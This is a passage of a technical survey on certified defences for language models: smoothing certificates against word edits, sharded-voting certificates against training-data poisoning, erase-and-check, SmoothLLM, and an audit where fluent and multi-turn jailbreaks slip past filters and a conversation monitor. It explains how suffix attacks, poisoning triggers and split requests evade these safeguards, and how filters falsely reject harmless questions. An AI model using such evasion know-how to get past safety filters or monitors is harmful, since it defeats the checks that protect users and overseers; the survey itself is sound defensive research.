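The table's figures are too favorable, because a classifier that sees only two words of a review won't be right 99% of the time. Longer texts don't help if the attacker can change a fixed proportion of the words. Certifying robustness to changes in one word in ten means the classifier can see only about seven words on average, whatever the length of the text.

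Masking suits tasks in which a few scattered words are enough to give the answer. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) tested RanMASK, a 2023 method that masks a fixed share of the words and certifies predictions against word substitutions. With 90% of the words masked, it identified spam emails with 97.65% accuracy, compared with 98.02% for an ordinary classifier, and the average certified radius was 5.1 words. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.9% and the average radius was 2.3. On Yelp reviews, which had to be sorted into five classes, accuracy fell from 69% to 57% and the average radius was 0.6. These averages count each misclassified text as zero.

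### Why the clean score can't justify more

The proof assumes the worst whenever a changed token is visible, because the clean score alone can't rule out a classifier that behaves as badly as the bound allows. A real classifier would often ignore one odd word.

To see this, pick the *d* positions and the attacker's replacement words in advance. Now imagine a classifier that follows these rules:

- If any original word at those positions is visible, it gives the right label.
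- If any of the attacker's words is visible there, it gives a wrong label.
- If all *d* positions are masked, it gives the right label just often enough to bring its clean score to 0.99.

On the original text this classifier scores 0.99, like the one in the example. On the attacked text it scores exactly 0.99 − (1 − *β*<sup>*d*</sup>). Someone who knows only the clean score can't tell it from a well-behaved classifier, so no valid method can use that score alone to guarantee a higher score on the attacked text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, prove this for a broad class of smoothing methods by treating the search for the worst classifier as a knapsack problem. The items are the possible altered copies, each with one probability under the original text and another under the attacked text. The worst classifier reaches the known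 clean score with the smallest possible total probability under the attacked text.

A better bound needs more information, such as a proved limit on how sharply the network's output can change. Knowing that the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers can also improve the bound slightly, because such a classifier may not be able to match the required score exactly. But Chen and colleagues show that calculating this tighter bound can take exponential time.

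Even with a perfect clean score, where the classifier is right on every masked copy of the original, the bound on the attacked score is only *β*<sup>*d*</sup>. With 90% masking, that allows six changes, the same as a clean score of 0.99. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The noise can turn a picture into any other picture, however rarely, so a perfect score would show that the classifier gives the same label almost everywhere. Masking never produces a copy that contains the attacker's new words, so the clean score gives no evidence of how the classifier would treat them.

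Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary fixes this in principle, because any text can then turn into any other. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same clean score, random replacement gives a bound at least as good as masking's at any practical replacement rate. The improvement is tiny when the vocabulary is large. With 50,000 tokens, 90% replacement, a clean score of 0.99 and one changed token, masking guarantees a score of at least 0.89 under attack, and random replacement guarantees about 0.89002.

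### Insertions, deletions and reordering

RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover added or missing words. To cover those, Huang and colleagues delete random words instead of masking them, then classify what is left. This handles insertions as well, because random deletion can remove the words the attacker added.

Take a clean score *s* and let *β* now be the probability of deleting each word. Apart from a term that is usually below one in ten million, their formula for a fixed deletion rate gives these lower bounds on the attacked score:

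| The attacker | Attacked score is at least | Changes certified for *s* = 0.99, *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes *d* words | *s* − (1 − *β*<sup>*d*</sup>) | 6 |
| Inserts *d* words | *β*<sup>*d*</sup> × *s* | 6 |
| Deletes *d* words | 1 − (1 − *s*)/*β*<sup>*d*</sup> | 37 |

The bound for substitutions is the same as for masking. For insertions, random deletion removes all *d* added words with probability *β*<sup>*d*</sup>, leaving an ordinary random copy of the original. An attacker who only deletes words is much weaker, because the classifier has already voted on many copies without those words. A share *β*<sup>*d*</sup> of all copies lack the *d* deleted words, so if 1% of all copies get a wrong label, at most a share 0.01/*β*<sup>*d*</sup> of the copies without those words can be wrong. If an attacker can mix all three kinds of edit, the guarantee covers at most six edits in total.

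A fixed deletion rate removes about the same share of words from a tweet as from a long article, although the article can lose a much larger share and still be understood. AdaptDel raises the rate with the length of the text, so that longer texts keep roughly the same number of words. This complicates the proof, because one inserted word now changes the deletion rate for the entire text. On IMDB, AdaptDel raised the average certified radius from 2.35 edits to 2.86 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On spam, a version with rates tuned for each range of lengths had an average radius of 12.35, compared with 5.03 for a fixed rate, and its accuracy was 96.9% instead of 97.8%.

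Text-CRS, a 2024 framework, aims to cover reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonym substitution. It permutes the words and adds noise to their vectors, so its certificates hold only up to a limit on how far the vectors move. That limit is hard to translate into edits someone could type. According to Huang and colleagues, the certificates typically leave out some edits of even the smallest size.

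The results on IMDB show how different the certified sets are:

| Certified changes | Source or method | Result on IMDB reviews | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed synonym for every word | Jia and colleagues | 74.2% certified accuracy | Unlisted words, insertions, deletions |
| A listed synonym for every word | Ye and colleagues | 87.35% certified accuracy | Unlisted words, insertions, deletions |
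| Any words at a few positions | RanMASK | Average radius of 2.3 words | Insertions, deletions |
| A few edits of any kind | AdaptDel | Average radius of 2.9 edits | Most paraphrases |

A radius of two or three edits covers an enormous number of texts because an edit can put any word at any position. For AdaptDel, the median on IMDB was about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> texts. Jia and colleagues' synonym lists allowed 10<sup>31</sup> variants of a typical review. Neither number is much evidence of protection from a person rewriting the text, because nearly all the texts within a few edits are nonsense and a natural paraphrase is usually outside both sets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for changes that preserve meaning.

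All of these certificates are for classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. They can apply to a safety filter, but not directly to a chatbot, whose reply is a long sequence of tokens.

### Altered training data

The same reasoning works when the attacker changes the training data instead of the prompt. The input is now the whole training set, and the ball contains every training set that differs from the original in at most *r* examples. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied random noise to training labels to certify a classifier against an attacker who flips some of them. Many later certification methods don't use noise. They split the training set into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote.

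Altering one example affects only the model trained on that example's shard. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that this model will then vote however the attacker likes. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the result survives any *k* altered examples if:

> votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*k* + 1

This certificate does not require sampling random copies, so it has no chance of sampling error. The attacker may know the training data, the order of training and the design of the models.

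*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method from labels to generated text. The models vote on one token at a time. Changing one token can affect everything after it, so certifying a passage as fixed requires a certificate for every token in it.

A certificate can guarantee stability, meaning that the attacker can't change the output at all, or validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Stability matters if the model is giving a quantity of a chemical, where any change could be dangerous. Validity is more relevant to advice about cleaning a kitchen, where the reply can begin with "You" or "To" but must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

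Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker has to make one particular token win. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token. "Water" gets 48 votes, "soap" gets 42 and "ammonia" gets 10. The lead is six, so the choice of "water" is certified against only two altered examples. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to take votes from both "water" and "soap". Moving 23 votes gives "ammonia" 33, but the other two still share 67, so one of them has at least 34, and the attacker needs to move 24. Ghitu and Wicker give an algorithm that computes this minimum for any distribution of votes.

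Their largest experiment tested an agent that chooses tool calls. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and used each shard to fine-tune a copy of OLMo 2, a language model with one billion parameters. They counted it as a win for the attacker if the agent switched to any other valid call. For the median test prompt, the attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set. With 500 models voting, the method can't certify much more than that, so the models must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the prompts.

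The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate shows only that an attacker can't easily change a call, and the call may still be wrong. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three layers of each model, which let the models share most of the computation. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of altered examples fell to 163.

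Open-ended replies were harder to certify. A second experiment used a set of human preferences between pairs of replies, split into 20 shards, which limits any ordinary certificate to nine altered examples. For the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, basic voting certified that one altered example could not change the first 5.75 tokens of a reply, on average. With nine altered examples, the average fell to 0.25 tokens.

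The validity results were better, but they depend on what counts as a successful attack. With nine altered examples, the ordinary certificate showed for 26% of prompts that the attacker couldn't force the first token of a given unsafe reply. A certificate for a whole group of prompts raised this to 95.5%. For the higher figure, an attack succeeds only if the harmful output persists across several turns, but a real attacker might need only one harmful reply. Validity also covers only the specified text, so a certificate that rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

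Splitting the data can help even where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a certificate with 20 shards could cover, to make models insert a chosen name into their replies. In the worst case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble.

The certificates cover only the data that was split into shards. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same copy of OLMo 2, so text planted in its original training data could influence every vote. Extending the guarantee to that data would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text. Each certificate also applies to only one prompt. If an attacker can also change the prompt, for example by adding a trigger phrase that the poisoned examples taught the models to obey, the models have to vote again and the new result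 needs its own certificate.

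## What do the certified defences against jailbreaks promise?

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that adds a guarantee to any safety filter. It guards only against the filter labelling a harmful prompt safe, because that is the only mistake a jailbreaker needs. A certificate for a film-review classifier, by contrast, prevents an attacker from changing a label in either direction.

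### Erase-and-check

The simplest version deals with an attacker who adds tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, as the GCG attack does. The developer chooses *d*, the maximum number of tokens to erase. The procedure then handles each prompt as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labelled any of these texts harmful.

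The proof starts with a harmful prompt *P* that the filter recognises, to which an attacker adds a suffix *α* of at most *d* tokens. At some point the procedure has erased exactly the added suffix, which leaves *P*. The filter labels *P* harmful, so the procedure rejects the full prompt.

Nothing in this argument depends on what the suffix contains, so it covers an attacker who knows everything about the filter. Some filters make random choices and recognise *P* only part of the time. The theorem allows for this. For every suffix of at most *d* tokens:

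> Pr[erase-and-check rejects *P* + *α*] ≥ Pr[the filter labels *P* harmful]

The same inequality holds for averages over a set of harmful prompts. A tester can therefore find the certified detection rate by running the filter on unaltered harmful prompts, without carrying out any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They instructed Llama 2, an older Meta model, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and it recognised 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the task, and it recognised all 120 of the AdvBench requests they had kept out of its training data. The certified detection rates are therefore 92% and 100%.

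Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter on its own, and with 20-token suffixes the filter labelled every harmful prompt as safe. With erase-and-check, the same filter provably catches all 120 test requests followed by any suffix of up to *d* tokens.

The certified rate stays the same however large *d* is, but a larger *d* can cause more false alarms. For example, erasing the end of the harmless question "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" can leave "How do I kill my neighbour", and the defence rejects a prompt if it labels any shortened version harmful. To reduce these errors, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, and trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%.

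Those safe prompts were easy cases, written by ChatGPT on subjects such as solar energy, Halloween and Marie Curie. A service whose users ask about poisons or computer security might reject far more legitimate questions. The theorem places no limit on such false alarms.

The guarantee is strong because a single harmful label is enough to reject a prompt. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same texts. With *d* = 20 there are 21 texts, counting the full prompt. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of the texts still contain part of it, which could be enough for a majority to be labelled harmless. A majority vote therefore cannot certify a suffix longer than half of *d*.

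Kumar and colleagues don't certify that their filter will still label safe prompts as safe under attack, because few users would want their own prompts rejected. That is reasonable for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection. An attacker could email someone a sentence that the filter labels harmful, and the recipient's assistant might then refuse to summarise the inbox.

### Added tokens in other places

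An attacker might also put the extra tokens in the middle of the prompt, or scatter them. The proof still works if the procedure tries every possible set of erasures, since one of them removes exactly the attacker's tokens. But the number of checks grows quickly. Harmful prompts in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so adding 20 gives a prompt of *n* = 36 tokens:

| Where the attacker may add up to *d* tokens | Checks grow in proportion to | Checks for *n* = 36, *d* = 20 |
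|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | *nd* | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | *n*<sup>*d*</sup> | About 55 billion |

For *k* separate blocks of up to *d* tokens each, the number grows in proportion to (*nd*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

On one graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds to cover two, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28.11 seconds to cover six. Llama 2 was much slower, so Kumar and colleagues tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens or on up to three scattered tokens.

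More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a safe text, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 531 would reject 41%. Real checks aren't independent, because the shortened texts resemble one another. Llama 2 rejected more safe prompts when it had more texts to check, but DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

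Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random sample of the shortened texts. With a 30% sample, it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The proof no longer holds because it requires checking the shortened text that matches the original harmful prompt, and the sample has only a 30% chance of including it.

### A reworded prompt

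The theorem applies to a harmful prompt *P* that the filter already detects, and it covers only tokens added to *P*. If an attacker replaces a word in *P* or rewrites the request, erasing tokens won't recover *P*. The theorem then applies only if the filter also detects the new prompt.

The 92% rate therefore applies to AdvBench, whose requests are short and blunt, such as one for a fake news website that spreads conspiracy theories. An attacker can write other requests. The Llama 2 filter misses about 8% of AdvBench prompts even with nothing added, and anyone who finds a wording it misses needs no suffix. A better filter would raise the certified rate, but the guarantee would still cover only additions to prompts the filter detects as harmful.

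### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas introduced SmoothLLM in 2023. It applies the voting idea behind randomized smoothing to a chatbot's replies:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and alter a share *q* of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

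The defence exploits the fact that GCG suffixes often stop working after a few characters change. Its original guarantee requires the suffix to be *k*-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed. Given *k*, one can calculate how often the random alterations will break the attack.

This condition is an assumption about the attack, so the defender can't control it. For erase-and-check, a tester can find out in advance whether the filter recognises a given harmful prompt. But nobody can test a suffix that an attacker hasn't written yet, and attackers will prefer suffixes that survive small changes. The condition belongs in the threat model, where it restricts the guarantee to attackers who use fragile suffixes.

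Even known attacks don't meet it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered GCG suffixes and measured how often the jailbreaks still worked. On Llama 2, the success rate fell gradually and followed this curve closely:

> success rate ≈ 0.292 × e<sup>−0.376*k*</sup> + 0.013

The curve levels off at 1.3% as *k* grows, so on this fit no number of changed characters stops every attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict condition with a probabilistic one. They call a suffix (*k*, *ε*)-unstable if the jailbreak works with probability at most *ε* once at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting *ε* to zero gives the strict condition.

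### Working through the probabilistic certificate

One of their examples has a prompt of 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix. SmoothLLM alters 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take *k* = 8 and *ε* = 0.05. The calculation has three steps:

1. On average, 10 of the 24 alterations fall in the suffix. The chance that at least eight do is 86.3%.
2. When at least eight do, the jailbreak fails with probability at least 0.95. The proof counts every other case as a success for the attacker, so each copy gets a safe reply with probability at least 0.863 × 0.95, or about 0.82.
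3. SmoothLLM blocks the attack if at least half of the copies get safe replies. With ten copies, this happens with probability at least 99.6%.

In general, if *α* is the probability that one copy gets a safe reply:

> *α* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × Pr[at least *k* alterations fall in the suffix]
>
> Pr[attack blocked] = Σ<sub>*t* ≥ *N*/2</sub> C(*N*, *t*) × *α*<sup>*t*</sup> × (1 − *α*)<sup>*N*−*t*</sup>

C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The defence requires ten replies for every prompt, and the judge has to read each one. Altered characters can also make an honest user's question harder to understand.

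The vote strengthens the guarantee only when *α* is above 1/2. If a new attack survives 90% of such alterations (*ε* = 0.9), the lower bound on *α* falls to 0.086, and the same formula with ten copies gives a guaranteed blocking rate of only 0.08%.

The guarantee therefore depends on *ε*, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate from known attacks. In their case study, an organisation accepts *ε* = 0.05 and uses the GCG curve to find the smallest *k* at which the success rate is below 5%, which is six. They note that PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, would need a larger *k* for the same *ε*. An attack that nobody has measured could need an even larger *k*, or its success rate might never fall below 5%.

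Another problem arises even for GCG, because the definition concerns a single suffix and the curve is an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the other 95% survive none. The average success rate is 5%, which seems to justify *ε* = 0.05 and the figure of 99.6%. But SmoothLLM would never block the 5% that survive, so an attacker who found one could use it every time.

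Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models, and that they tested only models with seven billion parameters. They also assume an attacker who can't see the random alterations or adapt to the copies. Their method is a sensible way to forecast how SmoothLLM will perform against attacks like the measured ones. It would give a security guarantee only if someone could prove a value of *ε* for every suffix an attacker might write.

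### Certifying the filter, the first word or the whole reply

Chen and colleagues certify a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, without making assumptions about how fragile an attack is. They let the attacker replace any tokens with any others, up to a stated Hamming distance. They describe three things such a certificate could cover.

Some certificates cover a safety filter. They show that the filter will still classify enough altered copies of the attacked prompt as harmful. Others cover the first word of the chatbot's reply. Many attacks try to make the model begin with "Sure", so a proof that it won't rules out those attacks, though not attacks with a different aim. A third kind covers the whole reply and gives a lower limit on the probability that a judge will rate it safe.

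The third target is closest to what people want from a chatbot, but the available bounds are too weak for it. If the service masks 25% of the tokens and the attacker replaces two, the certificate guarantees a safe reply only about 6% of the time, even with a perfect score on the original prompt.

The first-word target has the same problem. Chen and colleagues set its threshold at 1 − 1/*V*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, the threshold is 99.998%. To certify a single replacement by masking, the service would have to mask more than 99.998% of the prompt.

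A filter can use a far lower threshold if altered copies of ordinary prompts almost never look harmful, because even a few alarms are then suspicious. Chen and colleagues certify a filter that rejects a prompt when at least 4.6 in every 100,000 altered copies look harmful. To choose this threshold, they took a set of ordinary prompts and made 100,000 altered copies of each. If none of a prompt's copies causes an alarm, its true alarm rate is below 4.6 in 100,000 with 99% confidence. Because they used these prompts to set the threshold, they don't claim to have measured how many honest users the filter would reject.

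### A radius of two tokens

Chen and colleagues tested their certificates on 50 AdvBench requests, altering 10% of the tokens in each copy of a request. A separate model tried to restore the altered tokens before the filter read the text. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the filter and random replacement, and 1.02 with Vicuna, a small open-weight model.

These radii depend on the very low threshold. Across six filter configurations, the average radius was about 1.6 tokens. Raising the threshold to 1% of copies cut it to between 0.8 and 0.9, and at 10% it was zero. The certificates also don't cover added or deleted tokens, so they don't apply to a GCG suffix, which adds tokens to the prompt.

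For short requests, though, a radius of two is almost the largest that makes sense, since replacing a few words can make the request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens one would have to remove from each request to eliminate its harmful meaning. On average, the largest radius that made sense was 2.12 tokens.

One configuration exceeded that limit: when GPT-4o restored the masked tokens, the average radius rose to 2.76, because GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful-looking request from its context even after the key words were gone. A larger certified radius can therefore mean that the filter rejects requests that are no longer harmful.

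Certified radii fall further short of the sensible limit on longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the average certified radius of a Llama 3 filter reached only 6.62, with 25% of tokens altered. Because the alterations are random, they sometimes remove words the filter needs.

The certificates also require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies per prompt, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. A working service would need many copies too. If a prompt's alarm rate is exactly 4.6 in 100,000, the service has to check 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one alarm.

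### The suffix result

In a second setting, Chen and colleagues report an average radius of 6.41 tokens for a filter based on Llama 3, again with random replacement. They left the first ten tokens of each request unaltered, added padding (a short string repeated 20 times) at the end, and then altered 25% of the tokens after the first ten. The radius is the number of tokens that an attacker may replace in that region. The attacker can't make the text longer, so the radius doesn't measure protection against an added suffix of six tokens.

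Altering more of the region gives a larger radius. The average radius was 11.47 at 50% and infinite at 100%. At 100%, the filter gets no information from the text after the first ten tokens, so its answer can't depend on what an attacker writes there or on the rest of an honest user's question.

Chen and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with any very large certificate against suffixes, including those from erase-and-check. If someone writes a harmful request and then adds "Do not answer this", the whole prompt is arguably harmless. Erase-and-check would still reject it, because erasing the addition leaves the original request.

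### Certificates and measured robustness

Chen and colleagues also measured how well several defences hold up under attack. Four were deterministic: they treat the same prompt the same way every time. One of these rejects improbable text, and the other three add reminders, examples or specially tuned text to the prompt. The researchers ran each defence with three open-weight models and counted how often the model refused 50 harmful requests. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

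How well the defences worked depended on what the attacker knew. When the researchers prepared suffixes against the undefended model, three of the four defences each kept Llama 3 refusing at least 90% of the time under every suffix attack tested. When they designed the attack with full access to the model and the defence, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence never refused, and the other refused 2% of the time.

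Under the same full-access attack, models with randomized defences, including SmoothLLM, refused between 62% and 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of security. An automated search builds on small improvements, and random alterations make those hard to detect, so the search can miss suffixes that would work. The suffixes were 20 tokens long, much longer than any the certificates cover. The true worst-case refusal rate for these defences could therefore be anywhere between zero and the measured rate.

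### CluCERT

Other researchers have tried to get larger certificates by taking account of meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify a language model that works as a classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method makes many copies and replaces randomly chosen words in each with synonyms.
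3. It converts each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar copies together, and keeps only the largest group.
4. The classifier labels the remaining copies, and the majority wins.

Suppose the shortened text has *n* words and each copy keeps *s* of them unchanged. According to the theorem, if an attacker replaces *d* words, the share of copies with any given label changes by at most:

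> *γ* × (1 − C(*n*−*d*, *s*)/C(*n*, *s*))

The fraction is the probability that the *s* unchanged words include none of the attacker's. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the replacement step preserves meaning. When *γ* = 1, the bound is the usual one for masking a fixed number of words.

A mask hides the original word, but a synonym reveals something about it. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the altered copies will contain words like "awful" where they would have contained words like "fine". If every copy replaces every word, so that *s* = 0, the formula allows no change in the result, however many words the attacker replaces. A glowing review and a scathing one would then have to get the same label. The theorem allows arbitrary replacements, but the bound can't be right for them. It might hold for an attacker who can use only words with the same synonyms as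 the originals, but the threat model would have to include that restriction.

The factor *γ* raises a similar problem. In an example with two labels, a text of 20 words, four of them unchanged in each copy, and a clean score of 0.99, the formula certifies two replaced words when *γ* = 1 and 11 when *γ* = 0.5. When *γ* = 0.48, the score cannot fall below 0.51, so the formula certifies all 20. A value of *γ* measured on sample texts would be an estimate, like *ε* in the SmoothLLM certificate, and a small error in it could greatly change the radius.

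Wang and colleagues also prove that grouping the copies increases the certified radius if it raises the right label's share and lowers the other labels' shares. Their algorithm puts the votes from the largest group into the same formula as before. But that formula compares votes over all the copies, and an attacker's changes might affect which group is largest.

The radius also applies to the shortened text. Changing one word in the original prompt could lead the ranking model to keep several different words, each of which would count towards the limit. Wang and colleagues report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier methods, in tests that included jailbreak defence. The larger radii are useful for comparing classifiers, but they don't establish protection against someone who can choose any words.

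### Tests with semantic attacks

A semantic attack is a jailbreak in ordinary fluent language, with no removable string that carries the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026), tested six defences on such attacks. It ran 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A safety classifier labelled the replies, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

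Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what they would expect if semantic attacks broke that assumption. Their attacker was non-adaptive, meaning the prompts were not designed against any of the defences. An adaptive attacker could do at least as well.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with a single prompt:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
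|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Neither defence made much difference on average. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for SmoothLLM. Changing a few characters doesn't alter the meaning of a fluent paragraph, so the altered copies carry the same attack and the vote mostly reflects how the model would have behaved anyway. The rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 is less certain, because it would occur by chance about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect, and the audit made 30 such comparisons.

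Erase-and-check was tested by removing up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens. The success rate was the same each time. For every prompt, the shortened versions were either all labelled safe or all labelled unsafe. This is what one would expect if the attacks had no suffix to remove.

The success rates are harder to interpret. Erase-and-check either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model easier to jailbreak. The rise from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek must have another cause, such as random variation between replies, errors by the judge, or a difference between the tested version and the published algorithm. In 283 test runs, all the shortened versions of the prompt were labelled unsafe, yet the audit counts 91 of these runs as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' procedure would have rejected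 all of those prompts if its filter had applied the same labels.

None of this contradicts either theorem, because neither guarantee applied to these attacks. The attacks didn't consist of a recognised prompt plus a short suffix, and changing a few characters didn't make them fail.

The audit found the same pattern in a defence that watches whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues gave each user message a score *ℓ*, positive if it looked more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation. The monitor keeps a running total:

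> *G*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *G*<sub>old</sub> + *ℓ*)

It stops the conversation when the total reaches a set limit. A classical theorem shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule is close to the fastest possible way to detect a change. The theorem assumes that scores are negative on average in ordinary conversations and positive on average once an attack has begun.

Pratap and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker spread a harmful request over four messages. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, or 12%. It raised alarms in 15% of the others. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, although the conversations seem to have been failed attacks, which a good monitor should also flag. Each message looked harmless alone, so the monitor's scores didn't rise when the attack began. DeepSeek-R1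 had refused all 100 single prompts without any defence, but the attack succeeded in 75.7% of its conversations.

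## Does a certified radius amount to a security guarantee?

A certified radius is a security guarantee only against an attacker who has to start from a given text and can't change it by more than that radius. Most people who attack language models don't have these restrictions.

### The certificate as a game

Take a safety filter that has a certified radius of *r* for some harmful prompt. Written as a security game, the certificate concerns the following contest:

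1. A test set supplies a prompt *x*, which the filter correctly labels harmful.
2. The attacker sees *x* and knows everything about the filter except its future random choices.
3. The attacker submits a prompt *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *r*.
4. The filter labels *x*′. The attacker wins if the label is "safe".

The certificate proves that no attacker can win this game for this *x*, barring a sampling error if it comes from randomized smoothing. The encryption game differs on almost every line:

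| | Encryption game | Certificate's game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input | The attacker chooses both messages | A test set supplies it |
| Permitted moves | Any messages, if the challenge pair is equal in length | Inputs within distance *r* of the starting input |
| Computing power | Limited | Unlimited |
| Winning condition | Guessing the coin flip | Changing the label |
| Bound | A tiny advantage | Zero, apart from sampling error |
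| Main assumption | Some problem is hard to solve | The attacker stays within distance *r* |

The certificate is stronger in some respects, since it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and needs no hardness assumption. But it restricts the attacker far more, because its distance limit excludes real attacks. The equal-length rule in the encryption game excludes only wins that would reveal no weakness in a scheme.

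Suppose all 520 AdvBench requests were 16 tokens long, about their average, and each had a certified radius of two substitutions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the certificates would cover about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> of the 10<sup>80</sup> possible prompts of that length. Nearly all of the uncovered prompts are gibberish, but the certificates would almost certainly not cover a request that an attacker writes from scratch.

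### Why would an attacker stay close?

Researchers limited how far an attacker could change an image because a large change can alter the correct answer. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". As Rando and colleagues explain, whether the attack has succeeded depends on the original picture, so researchers used a small distance as a stand-in for "still looks the same". A jailbreak has no such starting point, because the model should never produce the harmful reply, whatever the prompt. The attacker therefore gains nothing by staying close to a particular prompt.

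Even for images, the limit was often unrealistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by how freely they can choose the input. The most restricted attacker is given an example and can make only changes that no human could detect. Some attackers can change the example in any way that preserves its content, and others can submit anything that looks genuine. Others can submit any input that contains a certain payload, such as working malware, and the least restricted can submit anything at all.

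Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past a copyright detector. The pirate has to start from that match, but viewers will accept cropping or a recording of a television screen. These changes are very large when measured pixel by pixel. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defences against small changes studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. A jailbreaker has even more freedom than the pirate, because the request can use any words that get the harmful answer.

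*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to conversations. It certifies a model against an attacker whose every message stays close to a reference message, within five character edits in most of the experiments. If a conversation that has been safe so far stays safe through the next turn with probability at least *p*, it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 0.95, this lower bound is about 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

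Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with a property they call safety persistence. With probability at least *β*, each turn must leave the conversation safe and preserve a set fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of *β*<sup>*k*</sup>, which they say is better when *β* is larger than *p*. But under their definitions *β* can't be larger than *p*, because every turn that meets the stricter condition is also a safe turn.

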